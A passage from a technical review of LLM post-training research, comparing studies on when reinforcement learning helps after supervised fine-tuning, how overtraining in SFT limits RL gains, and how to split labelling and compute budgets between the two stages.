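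Averaging over a whole skill causes a more serious problem. Suppose the model always solves 85% of the prompts and solves each of the others about a quarter of the time. The headroom is then 0.15 × 0.65, or just under 0.10, and the rule excludes the skill from RL even though 15% of its prompts are nearly ideal for that training. In the diagnosis task that Murphy and Saenz studied, emergencies made up 7% of the test cases. With right-or-wrong rewards, such a small group could add at most 0.05 to the average, so the test could easily fail to detect it.

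The reward for the advertising agent was graded, so a success rate of 0.9 is only a rough guide to its threshold. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a headroom of 0.10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.07. The judges' score makes up 60% of the reward, so if inconsistent judging made that score vary with a standard deviation of about 0.12, that would be enough to pass the threshold. The software interfaces can also return different results for identical requests. High headroom is therefore weaker evidence that RL will help than it appears.

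### Eighteen later cases

Kolekar and colleagues then applied the rule to 18 new features from several lines of business, fixing each prediction before that feature's RL began. The predicted pattern appeared in 5 of 6 Imitation cases, 6 of 7 Lift cases and 4 of 5 Discovery cases, or 15 of 18 overall.

This is much better than always predicting the same pattern, which could have been right at most 8 times if every case ended in one of the three patterns. But with so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rule's accuracy runs from about 61% to 94%. Only the six Imitation cases bear directly on whether a developer can recognise skills that RL would improve little.

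Outsiders also can't check how the rule worked. The paper gives no value of $T$ or $H$ for any skill, no numerical definition of the patterns counted as correct, and no explanation of the three misses. Readers also can't reconstruct the rule from the original skills. The teacher scored 84.70 on campaign performance, in the Lift group, and 84.53 on non-disclosure, the only skill in Discovery. These scores are too close to explain why the two skills are in different groups, though teacher support isn't the same as the teacher's score. Amazon keeps the data, the interfaces and the exact number of test prompts confidential.

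The 12,000 H200-hours also exclude the 83 large experiments that Kolekar and colleagues ran before settling on the mixture of skills and other settings. A developer who had to repeat that search might save nothing on the first model. The recipe also transferred poorly to a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which ended 4.0 points above Control on non-disclosure but 5.4 points below it on identifying products. Because the paper gives no scores for that model after SFT alone, it isn't clear which stage caused the poor transfer.

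Each score in the main study averages 32 evaluations of the same trained model. These evaluations show how much the model's answers vary, but not how much the result would change if the whole training run were repeated. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), one RL setting seemed clearly better than SFT in a simple statistical test, but six training runs with different random seeds averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the original SFT model. The 11-point gain on non-disclosure would probably remain if training were repeated, but differences of one or two points between the advertising runs might disappear.

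### Comparing sampled answers with the model's first choice

Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate web pages and tried a different way to predict whether RL would help. They measured the model's success when it sampled its actions according to its probabilities, then subtracted its success under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most likely token. They expected RL to help only if sampling did better.

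On the 11 tasks in the main experiment, sampling succeeded 32 to 38% of the time and greedy decoding 49%. None of the 18 RL runs clearly improved on the SFT model. The best gained 3.6 points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 10.9, and higher learning rates seriously damaged performance. A later experiment used the same recipe on ten tasks chosen because sampling beat greedy decoding on them. Success rose from 20% to 42%, with a confidence interval for the gain from 8 to 40 points.

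The second experiment shows that the training worked, so a faulty recipe alone doesn't explain the poor result on the first set. Gan and colleagues call the first set "largely mastered", but its tasks had an average success rate of only 49%, and the SFT model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time on seven of the eleven. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems the model solves almost every time.

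The choice of measure may also explain part of the result, because RL improves sampled answers and the final tests used greedy decoding. Training could have raised sampled success from 35% toward 49% without changing the greedy score. Greedy tests suit a developer who will run the model that way, but they could miss a real improvement for developers who sample.

### Easier to predict failure than success

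The success rate itself is a simpler predictor. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 further-trained versions of two small mathematics models on problems outside their training sets. One of the two starting models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the SFT model that Kim and colleagues used. Among the 543 problems that it solved more than half the time, the correlation between initial success rate and later gain was −0.79. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a problem with a success rate of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, but that limit is useful to a developer deciding what to skip.

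On harder problems, the success rate predicted little about the gains. The correlation was 0.11 for problems the model solved between about 10% and 50% of the time, and 0.14 for those it solved less often. Duan also tried other measurements on the rarely solved problems, including the probability the model assigned to a correct solution and how often a larger model succeeded. The best of them, alone or combined, explained 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24% for the other.

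RL runs by different groups largely improved on the same problems, so the variation that the advance measurements left unexplained was not just noise. The best predictor of a new run's gains was an earlier RL run from the same starting model. The correlation between the two runs' gains was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance measurements combined.

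Such a record may no longer hold after another round of SFT. DeepSeek made the first of Duan's starting models by fine-tuning the second, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, yet the correlation between their gains from later training was only 0.25. The two models had very different limits on answer length, which may partly explain the low correlation. It still suggests that a developer should measure headroom after SFT, and again if the SFT changes.

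Eight rollouts are too few to classify single problems. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sorted 1,023 mathematics problems, marking a problem as hard if a model's success rate was below 0.1. When they measured the same model twice with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, only 63 to 73% of the problems marked hard at least once were marked hard both times. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 rollouts per problem. Kolekar and colleagues' test avoids most of this noise by averaging over a skill's prompts. With 250 prompts and right-or-wrong rewards, the standard error of the headroom would be around 0.01, which is small enough to classify a skill unless it lies close to the threshold.

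Even accurately measured headroom doesn't guarantee learning. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. At a 5% success rate, headroom is 0.29, so under the advertising rule such problems would go to RL. But for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the problems stayed below 10% after RL, even though the model had found at least one correct answer to each during training. Reusing old correct answers so that every group of eight contained one didn't help.

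Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter answers and found that models do improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for other hard problems. "Unlearnable" is therefore too strong, but RL on them still yields little improvement for the effort. Someone relying on the test could wrongly choose RL for such problems, which is a different error from wrongly skipping a mastered skill.

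### When the reward rises but the behaviour gets worse

Before training their clinical agents, Murphy and Saenz checked whether the ideal strategy for questioning patients beat the best fixed action by a useful margin, and whether the untrained model produced at least one near-ideal rollout in 12 on some of the cases. They consider failing either check a reason not to start RL, but they don't think passing both guarantees success.

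The size of the margin gave some guidance. In a task about adjusting the dose of a blood thinner, the ideal strategy was only 0.075 better than the best fixed action, and plain GRPO raised the average reward by just 0.01. In the diagnosis task, the margin was 0.161 and the average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285 over three training runs. But the model asked fewer questions, and its reward on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The test set contained only two such patients, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The advertising rule can also miss such losses, because headroom measures only how much more reward the model could earn, and the reward may not capture everything that matters.

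### A short trial run

A developer choosing between models, rather than skills, could run a brief trial. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes one that needs no correct answers. It rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, which over time tends to reinforce the model's mistakes. The researchers recorded the step at which the rewarded answers were almost never correct, which ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models.

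Models that lasted longer in the trials gained more from ordinary RL. The trials used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full RL on all seven models. The trials also predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and the average success rate, which measures headroom with 256 attempts instead of eight. However, seven models is a small sample, and the trials don't show which skills within a model to leave out. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* proposes using pass@k and the loss on held-out examples to choose among SFT versions of the same model.

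## Does more supervised fine-tuning leave less for reinforcement learning to do?

RL may add little after long SFT because the model already solves most of the problems, in which case a developer could shorten or skip RL. But the gain may also be small because SFT has made the model's answers so alike that RL has no better ones to reinforce, even though many problems remain unsolved. In that case, the developer would need to shorten or repair SFT instead.

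### Already good, or merely uniform?

Suppose three models attempt the same set of problems after SFT.

| Model | Average success rate | Average pass@8 | Informative groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied: solves every problem 60% of the time | 0.60 | almost 1 | 98% |
| Uniform: always solves 60% of the problems, never the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Skilled: solves every problem 98% of the time | 0.98 | almost 1 | 15% |

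The varied and uniform models have the same SFT score, but RL can improve only the varied one. Headroom (here pass@8 minus the success rate) is 0.40 for the varied model and zero for the uniform one. It is also close to zero for the skilled model, but because that model's success rate is already high. Entropy alone can't distinguish the uniform model from the skilled one, since both may have very little.

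SFT lowers entropy because of the way its loss works. At any point in an answer, let $q(a)$ be the share of training examples that continue with token $a$. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi_\theta(a),$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match $q$. If half the examples for 17 × 24 begin by splitting the 24 and half by rounding up the 17, the loss can't fall below 0.69, and the model does best by keeping both routes. With only one worked answer the loss can fall to zero, and every further pass over that answer takes more probability away from the other route.

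A held-out example that takes the other route then has a high loss. A token the model gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as nearly 700 tokens at 0.99. The loss on held-out examples can therefore rise while the model's accuracy is still improving.

### Higher scores after SFT, lower scores after RL

A model that has already mastered a task can gain less from RL, but mastery doesn't explain a drop in its final score. A lower final score after longer SFT suggests that the extra SFT did damage. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on open models, found that results after RL fell as the number of SFT steps rose. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which trained models on visual jigsaw puzzles, also found that starting with SFT could hinder RL.

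*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* examined this on a much larger scale, using more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number and kind of SFT examples and the number of passes over them, then ran GRPO and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. For every SFT recipe, they ran RL at least four times and reported the best result.

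Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving during SFT for up to four passes over the same examples, but its post-RL score stopped improving after two. Eight passes gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse post-RL score. Some repetition still helped, since in most of the experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

Training on the shortest worked answers raised the SFT score faster than training on random ones, but led to a lower score after RL. Short answers resemble what the model would have written already, so it learns them easily, and they probably teach it little about longer reasoning. A high SFT score can therefore be a poor guide to performance after RL, even when no example is repeated.

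The loss on held-out examples and pass@64 both predicted the outcome better than the SFT score did. The researchers estimated pass@64 from 256 answers to each problem. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual score after RL, where 1 means that the prediction ranked all the candidates correctly.

| What differed between candidates | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
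|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The SFT score puts most candidates in roughly the right order. But it is least reliable for choosing between a good model and one that has had slightly too much training, which is the choice a developer most needs it for. Held-out loss has no entry in the lower rows because examples from some sources are more predictable than others, so the losses aren't comparable. Pass@64 avoids that problem, but it takes at least 64 answers per problem.

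The Qwen3 model behaved differently. More SFT examples raised its SFT score substantially but didn't change its score after RL, while repeated passes over the same examples lowered its score after RL. The researchers left this model out of the main prediction tests because its final scores were so similar across SFT recipes.

### Thirty-two passes over the same examples

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested extreme repetition in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained EvoLM-4B, a small research model, for either two or 32 passes over a set of mathematics examples, then ran the same GRPO recipe on both versions.

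| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Success rate on MATH-500 before RL (%) | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Gap between pass@k and success rate (points) | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Average over eight benchmarks before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average over eight benchmarks after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

A training loss of 0.002 means that the model typically gives each token of the example answers a probability of about 0.998. After 32 passes, the model had nearly memorised the answers. Its average score was 0.9 points higher than the other version's before RL, but 2.1 points lower afterwards.

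Mastery can't explain this result, because a model that solves about 16% of MATH-500 still has plenty to learn. The two versions also had almost the same success rate, so the smaller gap means that the overtrained one solved fewer problems when given several attempts. The uniform model in the imaginary example shows the same pattern more strongly.

The overtrained model's gradients during RL were also larger than the other version's, but its weights moved less. This differs from what happens on problems a model has mastered, where the gradients vanish. Liu and colleagues think long SFT had moved the model into a region where small changes in the weights change the loss sharply. Large gradients that keep changing direction could then largely cancel out. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that rewards no longer change the model effectively.

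Their repair, called Rejuvenation, has two steps. It begins by averaging the overtrained weights with those of the model before SFT:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

This halves every change that SFT made. The second step finds the tokens on which SFT changed the model's entropy most and estimates how much each neuron (a single unit of the network) contributed to the model's confidence in them. It then resets the largest contributors, by default the top 1% for each selected token, to their values before SFT.

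Rejuvenation first cut the model's average score from 10.0 to 5.4. RL then raised it to 17.5, slightly above the 17.0 that the version with two passes reached. On the five mathematics benchmarks alone, the rejuvenated model scored 19.7 and the two-pass version scored 20.0, so the rejuvenated model's overall lead came from questions outside mathematics.

Most of the gain came from averaging the two sets of weights, which raised the score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0. Resetting the top 1% of neurons added only another half a point, and resetting the top 4% instead lowered the score to 15.6, so averaging is the better-supported part of the method.

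The result for agents is more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work. On retail tasks, the score after RL was 78.3 with moderate SFT, 70.3 with heavy SFT and 77.0 with heavy SFT followed by the repair. On airline tasks the order reversed, with 16.1 for moderate SFT, 19.9 for heavy SFT and 17.5 for the repaired model. They write that the repair matched or beat moderate SFT on both kinds of task, but on retail tasks the repaired model scored 1.3 points lower.

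### The case for training until the loss stops falling

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reach almost the opposite advice. They recommend continuing SFT until the held-out loss has levelled off, and starting RL only then. Their framework splits the best score a model could reach into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}},$$

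where $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after SFT and $PL_{\text{rl}}$ is the most that RL could add. They call the second part plasticity as well, but it isn't the same thing as in Liu and colleagues' paper. It falls whenever there is less left to gain, including when the model has simply become better.

The ceiling $A_{\text{post}}$ is an estimate. Ding and colleagues record the score as RL proceeds and fit an S-shaped curve to it. Apart from a small offset that they need for a few runs, the curve is

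$$P(x) = P_{\text{sft}} + \frac{A_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{sft}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}},$$

where $x$ is the compute spent on RL, $C$ is the compute at which RL has delivered half its gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling is where the curve would level off with unlimited compute.

They divide SFT into stages by its held-out loss. The stable stage is the period when this loss is within 2% of its minimum. After that, a loss up to 10% above the minimum counts as mild overfitting, and anything higher as severe. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 889,000 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 and started RL from twelve points during that training. Five of these points show the pattern.

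| Passes over the data | Score after SFT | Estimated gain from RL | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 0.6 | 73.0 | 7.1 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

The gain from RL halved early in SFT and then stayed roughly level, even over eight passes. The SFT score kept rising for a while, so the score after RL rose too.

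The advantage of waiting is smaller than Ding and colleagues suggest. They compare the peak of 84.0 with 80.7 for an early switch to RL, but the earliest switch, made after about a twentieth of the SFT compute, had an estimated ceiling of 82.5. Their curves missed held-out results by about 0.9 points on average, and estimating the ceiling for an early switch requires extrapolating a larger gain. The data therefore support a modest benefit from longer SFT but don't establish its size.

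On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, they report the best scores the model reached within 200 steps of RL, so this test doesn't rely on extrapolation.

| SFT steps | Score after SFT | Gain from RL | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.8 | 14.7 | 74.5 |
| 172 | 75.7 | 3.1 | 78.8 |
| 1,720 | 78.6 | 1.2 | 79.8 |

RL added the most to the SFT recipe that produced the worst final model, so choosing a recipe by how much RL added would mean picking the one that finished 5.3 points behind. The recipe that produced the best model gained only 1.2 points from RL, and a developer might reasonably ask whether that was worth the compute.

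The result was similar for Llama3.2-3B. Starting RL in the stable stage led to a score of 70.4, while the best run that switched to RL earlier scored 65.5. RL without SFT raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0.

Ding and colleagues also compare the sequence with methods that mix the two stages. With Qwen2.5-7B, SFT alone peaked at 76.9 and SFT followed by RL reached 78.1. The estimated ceiling was 74.3 for RL alone and 72.7 for LUFFY, which adds expert answers to the model's own rollouts during RL. The comparison was uneven, because SFT used 889,000 expert answers and the mixed methods used about 37,000. In a further trial, the mixed methods were given the larger set, but training stopped after 400 steps of 64 problems each, which is under 3% of the set. The results show that a lot of SFT helps, but they are weaker evidence about which way of combining the stages is better with equal data.

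### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the conflict comes from how often the model sees the same examples. Ding and colleagues also ran a case of severe overfitting, in which the 7B model went through 102,000 easy examples about 31 times. The remaining gain from RL collapsed and the final ceiling dropped quickly. Liu and colleagues, who compared two passes with 32, also found damage at the higher number. Their comparison doesn't show where damage begins, so it doesn't contradict the advice to train until the held-out loss levels off.

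The results for eight passes are harder to reconcile, since eight passes hurt Mistral in *Quagmires* but not Qwen2.5-7B in Ding and colleagues' main experiment. The amount and variety of data may explain part of the difference. A set of 889,000 examples contains many different ways to continue similar pieces of reasoning, so repeating it does less to limit the model to one of them.

In Ding and colleagues' figures, the 7B model scored 74.1 both after four passes over a set of only 1,000 examples and after one pass over the 889,000. The estimated gain from RL was 2.5 points in the first case and 6.9 in the second. If the gain depended only on how good the model already was, the two should have been about equal. The small set's answers also averaged 9,884 tokens, longer than the 8,192 that the model could write during RL, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone.

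Both groups find held-out loss informative, although *Quagmires* warns against comparing it between data sets. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring every model's loss on the same 199 examples. Across their data sets, the correlation between the lowest loss and the highest ceiling was −0.92.

The starting model matters as well. Llama3.2-3B gained almost nothing from RL until SFT had taught it to solve some problems, while the Qwen3 model in *Quagmires* did well with RL alone. Qwen3 had probably been trained on a lot of similar reasoning before SFT, so the worked examples would teach it less but could still make its answers just as uniform.

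The studies also used different RL methods. Liu and colleagues and *Quagmires* used GRPO. In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues added dynamic sampling, which replaces uninformative groups, and loosened the limits on raising a token's probability. In one test, they took the 7B model after about six passes over the 889,000 examples and ran RL on the same set of problems. Plain GRPO soon collapsed, while the version with dynamic sampling reached 78.1.

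This is some of the most direct evidence that RL on well-practised problems can do harm, although Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the problems the model had mastered. All-correct groups can't have caused the collapse through their rewards, but they could have contributed by leaving few informative groups in each batch, which makes the update noisier. The training recipe also included a small entropy bonus, which keeps pushing the model toward more random answers when the rewards provide no signal to counteract it.

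Finally, the studies measure success differently. Ding and colleagues' ceiling assumes unlimited RL, while Liu and colleagues and *Quagmires* report scores after a limited amount. A model that learns slowly but steadily can have a high ceiling and still score poorly after limited RL. The limited-RL score is usually more relevant to a developer with a fixed budget, and the 14B experiment suggests that long SFT can do well on that measure too.

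### Keeping several routes open during SFT

If uniform answers are the problem, a developer can try to prevent them during SFT, most obviously by training on varied examples. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called EquivAug, which rewrites the steps of a worked answer without changing its result. It might replace $a(b+c)$ with $ab+ac$, for instance. A solver checks each new version, and a language model turns it back into ordinary prose.

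On grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.8 after SFT on EquivAug examples and 72.2 after SFT on paraphrased answers. After GRPO the order reversed, with 76.4 for EquivAug and 75.2 for paraphrasing. Changing the reasoning left more for RL to use than changing the words did, despite the lower SFT score. Across three models and two data sets, the variety of a model's reasoning after SFT had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with its accuracy after RL.

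This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Each correlation is based on a ranking of only four ways of preparing the data, and some of EquivAug's improvements are tiny. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 76.95 on the word problems against 76.87 for the original answers, a difference of about one question in 1,319. More rewriting isn't always better, since allowing up to 20 versions of an answer gave worse results than allowing five.

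Other methods change the SFT loss but not the examples. Proximal SFT uses GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare Proximal SFT with their own method, EKSFT, in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*.

EKSFT is more selective about which tokens the model learns to copy. In each batch, it finds the tokens where the model is most uncertain and those where its predictions have moved furthest from the original model's. It trains the model to imitate the example everywhere except at these tokens, where several continuations often make sense. Two extra terms in the loss keep entropy high at the excluded tokens and discourage further drift.

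They gave Qwen3 models 3,000 examples for SFT and 43,000 problems for RL, then averaged scores over four sets of competition problems.

| Model | SFT method | Success rate after SFT (%) | Success rate after RL (%) | Pass@32 after SFT (%) | Pass@32 after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| | Ordinary | 41.0 | 45.8 | 63.3 | 70.2 |
| | Proximal | 38.6 | 45.9 | 57.4 | 68.4 |
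| | EKSFT | 41.7 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 31.2 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 70.1 |
| | Ordinary | 39.1 | 48.3 | 70.4 | 72.7 |
| | Proximal | 31.1 | 47.8 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| | EKSFT | 43.1 | 51.1 | 71.8 | 78.3 |

Ordinary SFT raised pass@32 here, so if training on this little data reduced the model's variety, 32 attempts per problem weren't enough to show it. But on the AIME 2025 problems, the original 8B model overtook the one trained with ordinary SFT once both had about 140 attempts per problem. A developer who uses pass@k to look for lost variety may therefore miss it if $k$ is too small.

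EKSFT led on every average after RL, though the tests are small. With EKSFT, the 4B model's pass@32 was 5.6 points higher than with ordinary SFT, which amounts to eight more problems solved out of 173.

The 8B model gained 16.7 points from RL after Proximal SFT, compared with 9.2 after ordinary SFT, but its final score was still half a point lower. It had learned almost nothing from the examples during Proximal SFT, so it started RL about 8 points behind. After EKSFT, the model gained the least from RL, 8.0 points, but finished with the highest score of the three.

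## How should a fixed budget be split between the two stages?

A developer who plans to use both stages must decide how much to spend on each, and the answer depends on what is scarce. An annotation budget limits how many examples people or other models can label. A compute budget limits the processing. (Dividing RL's own compute among model size, rollouts and scoring, as Wilhelm and Kao do, is a further choice.)

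A mathematics problem with a known answer uses one label from the labeling budget, whether the model attempts it once or 64 times. But training on that problem takes nearly eleven times as many operations in RL with eight rollouts as in SFT. A split that uses labels efficiently can therefore waste compute.

Most research on the split counts labels rather than compute, on the grounds that labels cost more. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimate that training on one example costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 in compute. A human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00, and one written by a language model costs about $0.001. But their compute figures cover SFT and a second stage that generates no rollouts. With long rollouts and machine-written labels, compute could easily become the larger expense.

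### Dividing a fixed number of labels

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) ran more than 1,000 training runs with budgets from 100 to 20,000 labelled examples. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. At each budget, SFT got all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples, and the second stage got the rest.

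The second stage mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on fixed pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Each pair counts as one labelled example.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, a mixture of SFT and preference data did better, and the best share for preference data tended to grow with the budget. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 examples with three-quarters used for SFT. One of those tasks was mathematics, where even the best mixture beat SFT alone only modestly. These results are compatible because scores rise slowly as data is added, so a small gain in score can require four times as much data.

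Dropping SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the Llama model's answers to grade-school problems and found that, before fine-tuning, the model often gave only a word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. DPO on 10,000 pairs encouraged some working but didn't teach the model the required format or make it much more accurate. Moving a tenth of the budget to SFT fixed the format, and a share this small improved results on mathematics tests by 15 to 20%.

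The failure probably occurred because DPO discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and step-by-step working was very different from what the model did at first. Weakening that restraint helped a little. On tasks that were mostly about style, adding SFT examples helped more gradually.

These comparisons assume that every label costs the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the mathematics data in early 2025, a worked answer cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. Published prices for human work are closer together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer and $0.67 for a judgement. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried price ratios from ten to one in one direction to five to one in the other. At most of these ratios, preference data was still the better value after some initial SFT. SFT was the better value when the budget was small or when answers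 were much cheaper than judgements.

### How flat is the optimum?

The best of five splits might beat the next best by a fraction of a point, and a second training run could reverse the order. Wang and colleagues therefore look for all the splits that come close to the best. If $r$ is the share of the budget that goes to SFT and $P(r)$ is the final score, the near-optimal region is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \big\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\big\},$$

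where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose a model scores 60, 72, 76, 75 and 68 when SFT gets 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the examples. With a 5% tolerance the cutoff is 72.2, so the region runs from 50 to 75% and has a width of 0.25. With a 10% tolerance the cutoff falls to 68.4, the 25% split also qualifies, and the width doubles to 0.5.

They measured the region on the same four tasks, with Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. Results from budgets below 5,000 examples were too erratic for the main analysis. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the region covered 55 to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks at a 10% tolerance.

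Scores change little enough near the best split that the exact ratio is unimportant, but a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80, one that scores 72 still counts as near-optimal. Many of the improvements to RL in earlier sections were worth only one to three points. And if scores rise as slowly with data as Raghavendra and colleagues found, the few points a developer loses to a worse split may be as many as a far larger budget would have added.

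The range of splits that score within 10% of the best generally gets wider as models get larger. This is partly because 10% of a high score is more points than 10% of a low one. To check for this effect, Wang and colleagues fixed the tolerance in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The widening largely remained for the Qwen models on mathematics and instruction following. It weakened for Llama and reversed on mathematics, where only one of the five splits was within the tolerance for the 8-billion-parameter model. They therefore don't treat the widening as proof that large models are less sensitive to the split.

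A wide region of near-optimal splits can also mean that the model had little to learn. On a reward model's helpfulness scale, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 2.0 before any fine-tuning and only about 2.3 after fine-tuning with the larger budgets. A 10% tolerance puts the near-optimal cutoff at 2.07, so the model almost qualifies without fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues recognise that saturation may explain why scores vary so little across splits. In that case, a developer's best decision may be to spend very little on either stage.

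### Finding the split with a small model

The region is useful in practice because it carries over from small models to large ones more reliably than the single best split does. Wang and colleagues suggest the following procedure.

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it with each of the five splits, using the number of examples planned for the large model.
2. Choose a tolerance of 5 to 10% and note which splits fall within it.
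3. Train the large model with the split in the middle of that range.

In their existing runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the split carried over from the small model was near-optimal for the larger one in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%. For three combinations of task and model family, they also compared this approach with dividing the examples equally. The table gives the share of trials in which each approach was near-optimal for the larger model.

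| Task and model family | Tolerance | From the small model | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Splitting the budget equally is a reasonable default only if a loss of up to 10% is acceptable. At the stricter tolerance, an equal split often falls outside the range of acceptable splits, because that range may be narrow and far from the middle.

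Searching for a good split is cheap when the second stage is DPO. With 10,000 examples, testing five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU-minutes and cost around $2, the same as a single run on the 8-billion-parameter model. Testing all five on the larger model would have taken about 500 GPU-minutes. Most of the results come from one training run per setting, though the general pattern held across three random seeds on two of the tasks.

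### What preference data leave out

Both studies rely mainly on DPO. Unlike the RL in the rest of the debate, DPO doesn't have the model generate answers during training, so the model doesn't explore and can't waste eight rollouts on a problem where they all earn the same reward.

DPO also gets a signal from problems the model has mastered. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

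$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training discourages drift from it. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair pulls on the weights in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training the model and its frozen copy are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. This is true even for a problem the model always solves, because the data set supplies a rejected answer that the model might never write. In GRPO the same problem would produce an all-correct group and no update.

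The weight shrinks later, once training has made the model favour the preferred answer much more strongly than its frozen copy does. How much it shrinks depends on how far the model has moved during DPO, which a problem's success rate doesn't determine. The DPO results therefore help in deciding how many labels of each kind to buy, but they provide almost no evidence about whether rollouts on mastered problems are a waste.

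Wang and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with GRPO, using four rollouts per prompt. The region again widened as the tolerance increased, and it again carried over from small models better than the single best split did. The results fluctuated more, particularly for helpfulness.

This makes it more likely that the flat optimum is a feature of two-stage training in general, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of mastered problems. With four rollouts, a problem the model solves 90% of the time gives an all-correct group 66% of the time, but the frequency of such groups was not reported. On summarisation and helpfulness the rewards were graded, so ties within a group would have been rare.

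They also measured the budget in GPU time for mathematics with the Llama models. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, and when they set the ratio at two, the near-optimal region almost disappeared. For the 1-billion-parameter model, only one split qualified, even at a 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the region's average width was 0.13 at a 5% tolerance and 0.25 at 10%.

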